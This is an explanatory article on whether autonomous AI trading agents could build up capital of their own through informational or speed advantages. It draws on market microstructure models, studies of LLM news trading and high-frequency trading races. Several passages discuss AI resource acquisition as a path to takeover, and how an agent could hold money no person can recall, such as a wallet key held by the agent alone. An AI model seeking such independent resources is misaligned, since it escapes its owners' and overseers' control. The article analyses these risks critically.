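# Could autonomous AI agents accumulate capital through informational advantage in markets?

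## What the question asks and what it assumes

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that decides and acts over many steps without a person approving each one. Several brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges opened their platforms to such agents in 2026, so agents now trade with real money, mostly on the account owner's instructions. In principle, an agent might also learn something about a price before other traders do, or draw a better conclusion from public information, and use that informational advantage to accumulate money under its own control.

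Suppose an agent starts with $10,000 and estimates that one company's shares, which trade at about $50, are worth $50.50. The estimate is correct, and it is better than other traders' estimates. Four things must be true for the agent to end up with large resources of its own.

To accumulate capital through informational advantage, an agent needs an advantage that is real and lasting. One correct estimate may be luck, and even a real advantage disappears once rivals get the same data or run the same model.

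The agent must then turn its edge into profit. Trading costs reduce that profit, and so do other traders, who adjust their prices when they suspect that somebody knows more than they do.

A one per cent profit on $10,000 is only $100, so to accumulate substantial capital, the agent must profit from its informational advantage many times, with larger and larger sums.

Finally, the agent must control the proceeds. Independent resources are money that an agent can spend as it chooses and that no person can readily take back. A balance in a customer's brokerage account does not qualify. A hedge fund's trading programs can profit from an edge and compound the gains for years, but the fund's investors own the money.

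### Some market terms

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell, each with a price and a quantity. Suppose the book for the shares in the example looks like this when the agent arrives:

| Offer | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| To sell | $50.04 | 150 |
| To sell | $50.02 | 100 |
| To buy | $49.98 | 300 |
| To buy | $49.96 | 400 |

The highest offer to buy is the bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the ask. The four-cent gap between them is the bid-ask spread. Many of the standing offers come from market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the spread. Anyone who wants to trade immediately pays it.

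With its $10,000, the agent can buy 100 shares at $50.02 and another 99 at $50.04. If the whole book then moves up by fifty cents, as the agent's estimate implies, it can sell all 199 at $50.48 and gain $89.56. It would have gained $99.50 if it could have traded at the midpoint between bid and ask, so trading costs of about $10 reduced its gain by a tenth. These costs are the same however good the estimate is, so an estimate only five cents better than the market price would have earned the agent one cent in total.

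Part of that cost is price impact. The agent's own order used up the cheapest shares, so it paid more for the rest. The effect is trivial at this size but grows with the order. An agent that made the same 0.9% on every trade and reinvested everything would turn $10,000 into $10 million in about 770 trades, or roughly three every trading day for a year. By then it would be ordering nearly 200,000 shares at a time from an order book that showed 250 for sale near the going price. A strategy's capacity is the amount of money beyond which price impact stops its profit from growing.

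Brokers and exchanges may also charge for trades, data vendors charge for their feeds, and someone has to pay for the agent's computation. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the US brokerage Robinhood plans to charge customers the standard usage rate for the AI models behind its agents, a cost that its executives call negligible for most transactions. But heavy research can be expensive for a small account. A bill of $50 a month would take 6% a year from a $10,000 account, compared with 0.006% from a $10 million account.

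To profit from a fall in a share's price, an agent must sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them. If the price drops from $50 to $49, the agent makes $1 per share, minus the borrowing fee. If the price rises instead, the potential loss has no limit. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, an early set of instructions to customers, limits agents to "long" share orders, which profit from a rise. An agent under that rule that knows a share is overpriced can do little except avoid it.

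Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, can speed up both the growth and the loss of a small account. An agent that borrows $10,000 to add to its own $10,000 doubles each gain and loss, before interest, and loses all its own money if its holdings fall by half. The lender will usually force a sale before then.

The Sharpe ratio is the usual measure of whether a return was worth its risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, normally per year. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 20%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The ratio also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to tell skill from luck. If returns in different periods are independent, a strategy with Sharpe ratio *S* needs about (2/*S*)² years before its average return is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for taking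 a result seriously. That is sixteen years for a ratio of 0.5 and one year for a ratio of 2. A trial of an AI trader that lasts a few weeks can therefore end in a large profit and still be weak evidence of skill.

### Three degrees of independence

"Autonomous" describes how an agent acts. It leaves open whose money the agent acts with, and on that point three arrangements differ greatly.

In delegated trading, the agent trades a person's account within limits that the person sets. The retail products of 2026 are of this kind. In June, the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which lets a customer connect an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to an account and instruct it in plain English. According to the launch announcement, customers could let the agent use their main account or restrict it to an isolated portfolio, where it couldn't see their other holdings.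 Exact caps on trade size and spending were to come "soon". In The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* (2026), Lincoln Murr, Coinbase's head of AI product, describes a personal set-up in which the agent rebalances a portfolio every week, reads the news, and may put $10 into anything that looks good. Murr also says that fear of an AI going rogue was part of the reason for the safety features.

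On 27 May, Robinhood (2026) announced accounts that let customers' outside AI agents trade, at first only in shares. An agent can use only the money that the customer has deposited in a dedicated account. The customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. At the end of September, the company added agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models to its own app and offered them to all of its roughly 29 million customers. These agents also have a dedicated account, and customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time and require it to ask before each transaction. By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts under the earlier scheme, according to Roberts.

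The tightest of these limits are optional. A customer can tell a Robinhood agent to look for opportunities overnight and to act without asking. Robinhood warns in its *Agentic Trading overview* that AI-driven strategies may "move quickly, and may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and it holds the customer responsible for every trade. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has warned that agents may act beyond what their users intended, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The same article describes an emerging standard for agents' permissions that includes capped order sizes and blocked withdrawals. The block on withdrawals matters most for the question of independent resources, because an agent that can trade but cannot move money out of the account has nowhere of its own to put a profit.

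An owner has slightly less control over an agent that can spend money, because the owner can recall a balance but not money already spent. Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card that an agent can use up to a limit the customer sets, and Coinbase has promised to let agents pay for data and computing power directly from the account. The loss of control hardly matters when the budget is small, but it would matter more if the budget grew with the profits.

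Discretionary management gives the agent wide latitude over someone else's money, much as a human fund manager has today. The owners set a broad mandate, check results occasionally, and may need days or months to withdraw their money. The agent could therefore move large sums and influence prices while owning nothing. Professional trading desks do not expect to give agents this much latitude soon. Traders in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) point to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

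The remaining arrangement is control of money that nobody can recall, and only this one gives an agent fully independent resources. The simplest example is a blockchain wallet. Whoever holds its secret key can spend what is in it, and no bank can reverse a payment. An agent that alone held such a key would in practice have its own money, whatever the money's legal status. However, an agent can also use a wallet without controlling the key. The payments company Circle sells wallets that let an agent hold funds and make transactions by itself, but Circle's *Agent Wallets* documentation describes a key in two parts, neither of which the agent ever sees. The customer keeps custody and sets the spending policy, so this is another form of delegated trading.

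### Where the question came from

Concern about AI systems that gather resources is older than any of these products. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so a robot that plans well will try to get both, even though nobody gave it a goal involving money. Where other people already hold the resources, Omohundro expects such systems to get them by any means that work, including trade, manipulation, theft and murder.

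The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this claim more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reason to file tax returns whatever else they want, even though they feel no urge to do it.

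Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to challenge the thesis. It concludes that an agent with randomly selected desires has no better than even odds of choosing what promotes resource acquisition. One reply is that the paper's models include no action that closely resembles earning money, so they cannot settle whether agents would choose to earn it. The dispute matters less for trading agents because their owners tell them to make money, a goal that Omohundro had to derive from other goals.

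Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) counts economic productivity among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, because it would earn money to fund the attempt, according to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. One participant in the group's discussion said that an AI that traded shares well enough to gather trillions of dollars, where hedge funds gather billions, would give its masters the means to pursue still more powerful AI. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it tolerated such dominance by one trader.

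Trading has several advantages as a way for an AI agent to accumulate capital. The profits can buy computing power, data and human labour. The work consists of reading, estimating and sending orders, which software can do without a body. Other traders on an exchange do not need to trust the agent or know that it is an AI. A new estimate can earn money within minutes, and the agent can reinvest the gain immediately. If AI systems come to judge prices much better than people do, an agent could become rich legally and without deception by buying low and selling high in small amounts on thousands of markets at once.

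The opposing view is that competitive markets leave very little profit to take. A trader who knows that a $50 share is worth $50.50 has a reason to keep buying until those purchases push the price to $50.50. Firms with billions of dollars, private data and the fastest machines compete to do this first, so the remaining opportunities should be worth about as much as they cost to find. Better AI need not change this, because competitors have it too. When millions of customers can use the same few models, prices will tend to reflect the conclusions those models draw from public news before any one agent can profit from them.

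On this view, an agent's ability matters only relative to that of its best competitors, and some writers on AI takeover agree. In Bostrom's book, abilities count as "superpowers" only if they substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom had already acknowledged in 2012 that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to pursue more resources. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of the book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted the more basic assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

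## How better information becomes trading profit

An informed trader can profit only if somebody else trades at the wrong price, and other traders try to avoid doing that. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), Kyle calculated how much profit remains once they take precautions. The simplest version of his model has one round of trading.

Everyone expects a company's shares to be worth $50 each, but the true value is uncertain, with a standard deviation of $2. One informed trader learns the true value. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the true value, such as needing cash or having savings to invest. Their orders cancel out on average, but their net order in any one round has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares.

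The informed trader and the noise traders send in their orders at the same time. A market maker sees only the total and cannot tell who placed which orders. A large net purchase might mean that somebody knows good news, so the market maker fills every order at the share's expected value given that total. Competition prevents market makers from charging more, so they break even on average.

Write *v* for the true value, *p*₀ for the value that everyone expects beforehand, *σ* for the standard deviation of the value and *N* for the standard deviation of noise trading. Suppose the market maker raises the price by *λ* for each share of net buying. An informed trader who buys *x* shares can then expect a profit of

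*x*(*v* − *p*₀ − *λx*).

This is largest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/(2*λ*), the order that moves the expected price halfway to the true value. The market maker anticipates this order and chooses the *λ* that makes the price right on average. Only one linear strategy and one price-impact coefficient fit together:

*x* = (*N*/*σ*)(*v* − *p*₀) and *λ* = *σ*/(2*N*).

The informed trader's expected profit, averaged over all possible values of the share, is ½*σN*, which here is ½ × $2 × 10,000 = $10,000.

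Suppose the price starts at $50 and the true value is $52. The price rises by one cent for every 100 shares of net buying, so the informed trader buys 10,000 shares, expecting to pay $51 and gain $1 on each. If the noise traders happen to sell 10,000 shares, net buying is zero, the price stays at $50 and the informed trader makes $20,000. If they buy 10,000 instead, the price rises to $52 and the informed trader makes nothing. The noise traders lose $10,000 on average, because their own buying raises the price they pay and their own selling lowers the price they get.

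The informed trader's profit therefore comes from noise traders, whose orders also hide the informed trader's own. If noise trading doubles, the informed trader can double the order without moving the price any further, and the profit doubles too. Without noise traders, the market maker would know that every order came from someone better informed.

An AI agent will rarely know a share's true value, but even a vague estimate can be profitable. If the correlation between the estimate and the true value is 0.1, the estimate explains only 1% of the variance in value, but the expected profit is $1,000, a tenth of what perfect knowledge would earn. Market makers expect to lose less to a poorly informed trader, so they move the price less in response to orders.

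An agent with a small account can't earn all of this profit. In Kyle's model, an agent that knows the shares are worth $50.50 should buy 2,500 of them, for an expected gain of $625. With $10,000, it can afford fewer than 200.

One round of trading halves the uncertainty about the share's value, measured as variance. Kyle found that when there are many rounds, a lone informed trader spreads the orders out, so the price incorporates the information gradually and reflects all of it only at the end. The trader can wait because nobody else has the information.

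### Many traders with the same information

If ten traders all learn that the share is worth $52, each allows for the effect of its own order on the price, but not for how that effect reduces the other nine traders' profits. Together they buy about 31,600 shares, three times as many as a lone trader would. The expected price rises to $51.82, which leaves 18 cents of profit per share. Each trader makes about $575, for a total of $5,750.

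*Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (Gong and Liu, 2011) builds on a 1992 model by Holden and Subrahmanyam and gives equations for any number *M* of equally informed traders. For one round of trading, the equations imply that each trader's expected profit is *σN*/((*M* + 1)√*M*) and that the price leaves 1/(*M* + 1) of the original variance unresolved.

| Traders | Profit of each | Profit of all | Variance left unresolved |
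|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $4,714 | $9,428 | 33% |
| 10 | $575 | $5,750 | 9% |
| 100 | $19.80 | $1,980 | 1% |
| 1,000 | $0.63 | $632 | 0.1% |

Rivals also can't wait patiently when trading takes place over many rounds, because each tries to trade before the others. As a result, the price reflects their information almost immediately. Gong and Liu found that the price incorporates this information even faster if traders must disclose each trade afterwards, although the traders then add random orders to disguise what they know.

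Ten copies of one AI model are in this position if they each work for a different owner, read the same news and reach the same conclusion. A single owner could have all ten trade as one and earn the full $10,000. To earn as much, copies with separate owners would all have to hold back their orders, as some trading algorithms have learned to do in simulations. If the agents in Robinhood's 150,000 accounts for outside agents all knew what the share was worth and had enough money to act on it, they would make about $52 in total.

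The traders make more in total if they know different things. Suppose the share's value depends on ten unrelated, equally important facts, and each trader knows a different one. Each then makes $1,000, which brings the total back to $10,000. An agent may therefore gain more by learning something other agents have missed than by slightly improving an estimate they all share.

### What happens when analysis becomes cheap

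In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices cannot fully reflect all information if information is costly. If they did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would have no research to reflect. In equilibrium, some traders pay for information and others do without, and enough mispricing remains for the informed traders to just cover their costs.

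In the example with several traders, suppose analysing the company costs $500. Eleven traders can each earn about $502.50 from the analysis, which leaves each with about $2.50 after costs. A twelfth would reduce each trader's earnings to about $444, less than the cost of the analysis, so nobody else joins.

If AI reduces the cost to $1 for only one of the eleven traders, that trader still earns $502.50 before costs and now keeps $501.50. The other ten are no worse off. But if the cost falls to $1 for everyone, more traders will join until there are about 736 of them, each earning about a dollar before costs and almost nothing after. Noise traders benefit most, because their expected loss falls from about $5,500 to $736.

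Cheap analysis could be worth more in shares that nobody studies. If a small company's noise trading has a standard deviation of 400 shares instead of 10,000, one trader with perfect knowledge of its value would earn $400, so nobody would do the analysis if it cost $500. A trader who alone could do it for $1 would make $399, or $399,000 across a thousand such companies. This profit also disappears once others get the same tool.

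The profit from cheaper analysis therefore goes to whoever gets it before others do or keeps their costs below everyone else's. There is some evidence of such an advantage among hedge funds. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites research by Sheng and colleagues, which found that funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4% a year higher than funds that did not. Funds that adopt new technology early may also be better run in other ways, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

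### Reading public information better

The informed trader in Kyle's model might know a private fact, such as the result of an unpublished drug trial, or might draw a better conclusion from published documents. Both bring the same profit in the model as long as nobody else reaches the same conclusion, but inside-information rules may forbid trading on the private fact. Rivals can end the advantage from better analysis by buying a better AI model and reading the same documents, but they can't work out an unpublished trial result this way.

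Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested whether a language model could profit from public news. They collected about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, and asked GPT-4 whether each was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. The model saw only the headline and the company's name. One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had abandoned its pursuit of its rival Humana and planned to buy back its own shares. A commercial sentiment tool rated the news as positive for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as negative because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

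Most news came out while the market was closed. A portfolio that bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news would have gained on 93% of days if it could have traded at the previous close. Nobody reading the news overnight could do that, and prices had already moved by the time the market opened. Prices then moved in the same direction by a smaller amount over the next day or two. By buying or selling at the open and reversing the trade at the close, the strategy made an average of 0.34% a day before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97, and gained on 58% of days.

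Trading costs could easily absorb this 0.34% return. The strategy's cumulative return was about 700% without trading costs and more than 100% when buying and later selling each holding cost 0.1%. At 0.2%, or ten cents on a $50 share, the strategy lost money because it paid that cost on both its purchases and its short sales, which used up the whole 0.34%. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern.

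The ability to sell short also mattered, because bad news accounted for 0.26 of the 0.34 percentage points of daily return. An agent limited to ordinary purchases, as Robinhood's early instructions require, would have made 0.08% a day before costs.

The profits were concentrated where one would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument. GPT-4's scores predicted price movements more than five times as large for small companies as for others. Prices absorbed earnings reports and clinical trial results immediately, but reacted slowly to news of executives trading their own company's shares and of presentations at healthcare conferences. Profits also depended on the model's quality. A strategy based on GPT-3.5 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, while those based on the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2 lost money.

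The GPT-4 strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang see this as suggestive evidence that prices absorbed news better as more investors used language models. In their theoretical model, traders who act on the same reading of the news push the opening price towards the value that reading implies, which leaves less to gain afterwards.

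The decline fits that explanation but does not establish it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too late for its public use to explain much of the fall between 2021 and 2022, and market conditions also changed. The Sharpe ratios for short periods are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 2 when measured over three months and about 1.5 over five months.

In a Stanford study, Ed deHaan and colleagues examined how much money investors had missed by not making full use of public data. They built an "AI analyst" from 170 public variables, including interest rates, credit ratings and the tone of companies' earnings calls (Walsh, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, 2025). It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and they retrained it every year on all the data up to that point (CXO Advisory, *"Hire" an AI Analyst?*, 2025).

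The researchers applied the AI analyst to the holdings of about 3,300 US share funds between 1990 and 2020. Once a quarter, it replaced shares it predicted would do badly with similar ones it predicted would do better, while keeping each fund's risk and number of holdings about the same. The researchers returned each fund to its actual holdings before the next quarter. The human managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst's changes added $17.1 million to that average, and it did better than 93% of the managers.

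Most of the predictive value came from simple variables such as a company's size and the dollar volume of trading in its shares. DeHaan's explanation is that information can be expensive to use even when the data are free. An investment firm could have done similar work, but it would have had to pay enough analysts to do it. Grossman and Stiglitz had this kind of cost in mind, and AI reduces it.

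The $17.1 million measures what one investor could have gained with a tool nobody else had. Random forests date from 2001, so no fund could have used this analyst in 1990. The simulated trades also left historical prices unchanged, but real trades on that scale would have moved them. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool.

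### Why backtests flatter language models

A backtest applies a trading strategy to past prices to see what it would have earned. The test is fair only if the strategy relies solely on information a trader could have known at the time. The Stanford researchers could enforce this by training their random forest only on earlier years. This is harder to enforce with a language model, because its training data may include news, prices and later commentary from the whole test period.

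Suppose a model trained on data up to 2024 has to decide, in a simulated January 2020, whether to hold airline shares. That data includes reports of the pandemic that grounded the airlines two months later. Telling the model to ignore everything after January 2020 does not remove what it learned, so it may avoid the shares and give a plausible reason that doesn't mention the pandemic. The backtest would then count a remembered outcome as a successful forecast.

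The usual remedy is to test a model on events after its training data end. Lopez-Lira and Tang began their test in October 2021 because the training data for their version of GPT-4 ended in September. The next model's training data may cover the same months, so a researcher who repeats the test with that model needs newer prices.

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade shares in 20 large US companies from March to June 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each day, the models received prices, recent news and their own trading history. Buying equal amounts of all 20 shares and holding them would have returned 0.4%. Eight models did better than that, but the best returned only 2.5%.

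Four months is too short to tell whether a difference of two percentage points reflects skill, particularly when every portfolio fell more than 11% from its peak at some point. The choice of shares could also affect returns more than the choice of model. Kimi-K2, which ranked first overall, gained 1.9% with 20 companies and 3.2% with ten, but lost 4.6% with five.

Hindsight can still affect a test after contamination is removed. Researchers tend to include variables already known to predict returns, but investors at the start of the test period may not have known about them. Someone who tries a hundred strategies on clean data and reports the best one will also overstate what it can earn.

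### Can AI agents learn from each other's trades?

Kyle's market maker learns from orders, and an agent trading against other informed agents should do the same. Galanis tested whether AI agents can do this. In each of 1,772 markets in January 2026, three agents took turns trading a contract that would pay £1 or nothing, and each had private information about the outcome. Their combined information always determined what the contract was worth. The agents traded with an automated market maker, so they did not need to find a buyer or seller.

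The markets had four levels of difficulty. The easiest had three yes-or-no questions. Each agent knew the answer to one, and the contract paid out if at least two answers were yes. In fact, all three answers were yes. The first agent to trade knows its own answer is yes, which makes the chance of a payout 75%, so it should move the price to £0.75. The next agent can infer from that price that the first agent's answer is yes, since otherwise the price would be £0.25. Its own answer is also yes, so it should raise the price to £1.

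In the hardest markets, each agent knew the other two agents' answers but not its own, and the contract paid only if exactly two answers were yes. All three answers were again yes, so the contract was worth nothing. The first agent to trade sees two yeses and cannot tell whether its own answer is a third, so it should set the price at £0.50. The second agent is equally unsure and should leave the price there. The third agent can then work out its own answer. If that answer were no, the second agent would have seen one yes and one no. The second agent would also have inferred from the £0.50 opening price that the first agent had not seen two noes, so the second agent's own answer had to be yes. It would then have raised the price to £1. Because it did not, the third agent should conclude that its own answer is yes and lower the price to zero.

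The agents made the easy inference but usually failed at the hard one. In the two easiest kinds of market, the typical final price implied a probability close to 1 for the correct outcome. That probability fell to 0.73 at the third level of difficulty and to 0.5, no better than a coin toss, at the fourth. People in similar experiments also rarely get beyond two steps of reasoning about what others know.

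Galanis ran another 576 markets in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better at the three easier levels, and at the second level every market ended close to the true value. At the hardest level, only 17% of markets did, compared with 19% in January. But fewer of these markets ended near the wrong extreme (10%, down from 30%), and more ended near £0.50 (66%, up from 38%). An agent that could make the full inference could have made a large profit in such a market by betting against a contract priced at £0.50 that was worth nothing.

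With perfect reasoning, the agents in the January markets would have earned an average of £25 each, at the automated market maker's expense. Instead, they lost an average of £46. Profits depended on how capable an agent was relative to the others in its market. With the group's average held constant, each extra point on an index of general AI capability was associated with about £14 more profit for the agent. Each extra point in the group's average was associated with about £11 less. By these estimates, if all three agents improved by one point, each would gain only about £3.

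## Speed as an advantage and who captures the profit

The informed trader in Kyle's model profits from knowing something that others don't. A trader can also profit from news that everyone sees at the same time, by acting on it first. Latency arbitrage means trading against an out-of-date quote before the trader who posted it can withdraw it. High-frequency trading (HFT) firms, whose automated systems compete on speed, are best placed to do this.

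### How a race works

Suppose an exchange near New York trades shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The shares are worth $50 each, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 at $49.98 and to sell 1,000 at $50.02. An exchange in Chicago trades futures, contracts whose value follows the same index. The futures price jumps by 0.2%, so the fund's shares are now worth $50.10. For a moment, the market maker is still offering them at $50.02, and whoever buys all 1,000 gains $80.

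Five equally fast HFT firms see the jump at the same time. One is the market maker, which sends a message to cancel its offer. The other four send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so only the first one counts, and each firm has a one-in-five chance of being first. Four times out of five, a buy order arrives before the cancellation, which traders call sniping, and the market maker loses $80 even though it was as fast as the other firms.

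Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges for races to trade first. Because exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one by one, a trader who is a billionth of a second ahead can take all the profit. In Kyle's model, a market maker loses money only to traders who know more than it does, but in Budish, Cramton and Shim's model it also loses to traders with the same information if their orders are processed first.

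Market makers recover these losses from the bid-ask spread. Suppose one such jump happens every hour and ordinary investors trade 4,000 shares an hour with the market maker, paying two cents a share more than the midpoint. The market maker collects $80 from them, loses an average of $64 to snipers and keeps $16. Each of the four snipers also expects to make $16. If the market maker narrowed its spread, it would earn less than a sniper does, so it would be better off sniping.

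With ten firms instead of five, the market maker loses the race nine times out of ten and keeps $8, and each of the nine snipers makes $8. Investors still pay $80. More competition divides the prize among more firms but does not reduce it. In the model, firms keep joining until they have spent the whole prize on speed. If a fast enough connection costs $8 an hour, ten firms each buy one and none makes a profit.

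Budish and his co-authors found this pattern in trading between S&P 500 futures and the largest fund that tracks the index. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. Firms spent heavily to keep up. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) cites the example of a privately built $300 million cable from 2010.

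### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data record only the orders that change the order book. If three firms try to buy the same stale offer, the data show the one purchase but not the two failed attempts, so researchers could not count races directly. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) solved this problem in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* by using the messages between traders and the exchange. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain every message about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. These 2.2 billion messages include the exchange's replies to traders who tried to buy or cancel too late.

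The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel an order in the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If orders had arrived at random, two would have come within 200 microseconds of each other only once or twice a day. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the average was 79. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange after a losing one and won only because of random delays in the exchange's computers. A share's races took up a total of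 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the trading volume.

The average race was worth about half a tick per share, or about £2 in total. A tick is the smallest price step the exchange allows. Winning did not guarantee a profit, since about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. Across all 350 companies, races were worth about £132,000 a day.

Six firms won 82% of the FTSE 100 races. The same six also made the first failed attempt in more than 80% of them, so other firms rarely came close to winning. In races, four of the six traded five times as much against other traders' offers as they supplied through their own. Traders outside the top six supplied 58% of the volume that changed hands in races and took only about 20%. The top six tried to cancel their own offers in about 35% of the races over those offers, while everyone else did so in less than 8%.

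Race profits equalled 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 42 cents for every $10,000 traded. Applying this rate to share trading worldwide, Aquilina and his co-authors estimated that the races were worth $4.8 billion in 2018. The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how strictly they define a race.

The $4.8 billion estimate covers only shares, so it leaves out futures, government bonds, currencies and options. It also omits trading on private electronic venues, and races in which slower firms could see that they were too late and sent no message. It may be too high in one respect, because some exchanges' volume figures include opening and closing auctions, where these races do not happen. The largest uncertainty comes from applying nine weeks of London data to the whole world, because countries differ in how many exchanges trade the same share and how far apart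 those exchanges are. The estimate is also the amount available before firms pay for the technology they need to win the races.

### What it is worth to be the fastest

The London data show who wins races but not how much each firm earns overall. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) uses a US regulator's records to follow 85 HFT firms that traded S&P 500 futures between August 2010 and August 2012. The median firm had a Sharpe ratio of 4.3. At that level, about eleven weeks of trading is enough to distinguish skill from luck by the usual statistical standard.

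A few high-frequency trading (HFT) firms earned most of the revenue, and their share did not decline over the two years. New entrants earned less than established firms and were more likely to leave the market. Firms that mainly traded against other traders' standing offers earned an average of 91% a year, adjusted for market risk, compared with 23% for firms that mainly made offers themselves. About 45% of the revenue of firms that mainly traded against standing offers came from other HFT firms. All of these figures are before computer and staff costs.

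A second study, *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017), tested whether speed itself explained the difference. It followed 16 HFT firms that traded shares in 25 large Swedish companies from 2010 to 2014, and measured how quickly each firm could place a new trade after someone accepted one of its standing offers. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10 over the five years.

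A firm's revenue depended more on its rank than on its absolute speed. After accounting for differences in strategy, the researchers estimated the following average revenues:

| Speed rank | Revenue per day (Swedish kronor) | Approximate US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest firm | 51,000 | $6,500 |
| Others in the top five | 26,000 | $3,400 |
| All slower firms | 11,000 | $1,400 |

The fastest firms made more money because they reached more opportunities first. They did not reliably earn more per krona traded, which suggests they were no better than their rivals at judging what a share was worth.

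Fast firms might also be better managed, so Baron and colleagues looked at what happened when firms' speed rankings changed. In March 2011 and September 2012, the Stockholm exchange offered faster colocation, in which traders rent space for their own computers in the exchange's data centre. After these upgrades, three firms moved up the ranking and four moved down, and revenue grew more at those that moved up. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because it comes from only seven firms. Firms also chose whether to buy the upgrade, and those with the most promising strategies may have had the most reason to buy it.

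Revenue in Sweden was about as concentrated at the end of the five years as at the beginning. In their first three months of trading a share, new entrants were 23 to 135 thousandths of a second slower than established firms, a huge gap when firms compete over millionths of a second.

This evidence dates from 2010 to 2015, so it can't show which firms lead today or how much of the profit they take. The largest trading firms have grown enormously since then, but their total revenues don't show how much they earn from speed. Wherever an exchange processes orders one at a time, the second-fastest firm in a race still gets nothing, which is why the profit was concentrated.

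### What AI changes about the race

A large language model typically takes seconds to answer a question, while the fastest traders in the London data could respond to a message from the exchange in 29 microseconds. One second is about 34,000 times as long, so an agent that had to query the model before each trade would lose every race.

However, the model can do its analysis beforehand, writing and testing the high-speed trading code and searching for pairs of prices that move together. Before an inflation announcement, for example, an agent could decide which shares to buy or sell for every figure the government might publish. A simple program would then look up the right order when the figure came out. The agent's profit would still depend on how fast the program ran and where its server was.

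Most of the barriers to winning races lie outside the code:

| Barrier | What a fast firm has | How far AI could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Computers inside the exchange's data centre | Hardly at all, since somebody must rent the space |
| Links between markets | Microwave towers, undersea cables and, more recently, satellites | Hardly at all |
| Hardware | Trading rules built into chips instead of software | A model can help design the chips, but somebody must pay for them and install them |
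| Data | A direct feed from each exchange, faster than the combined public feed | Hardly at all, since exchanges sell the feeds under contract |
| Market access | Exchange membership, or an account with a member | Hardly at all, since a member has to accept the trader as a client |
| Expertise | Engineers who know how to save microseconds | Potentially a great deal |

A firm that already wins races can manage these costs. The HFT firm Virtu spent about 10% of its $685 million trading revenue in 2014 on communications and data processing, according to the company accounts that Baron and colleagues examined. A newcomer would have to pay a comparable amount, about $69 million, before earning any revenue. Spending half as much might gain it very little, because a firm that is slightly slower than the leaders still loses races to them.

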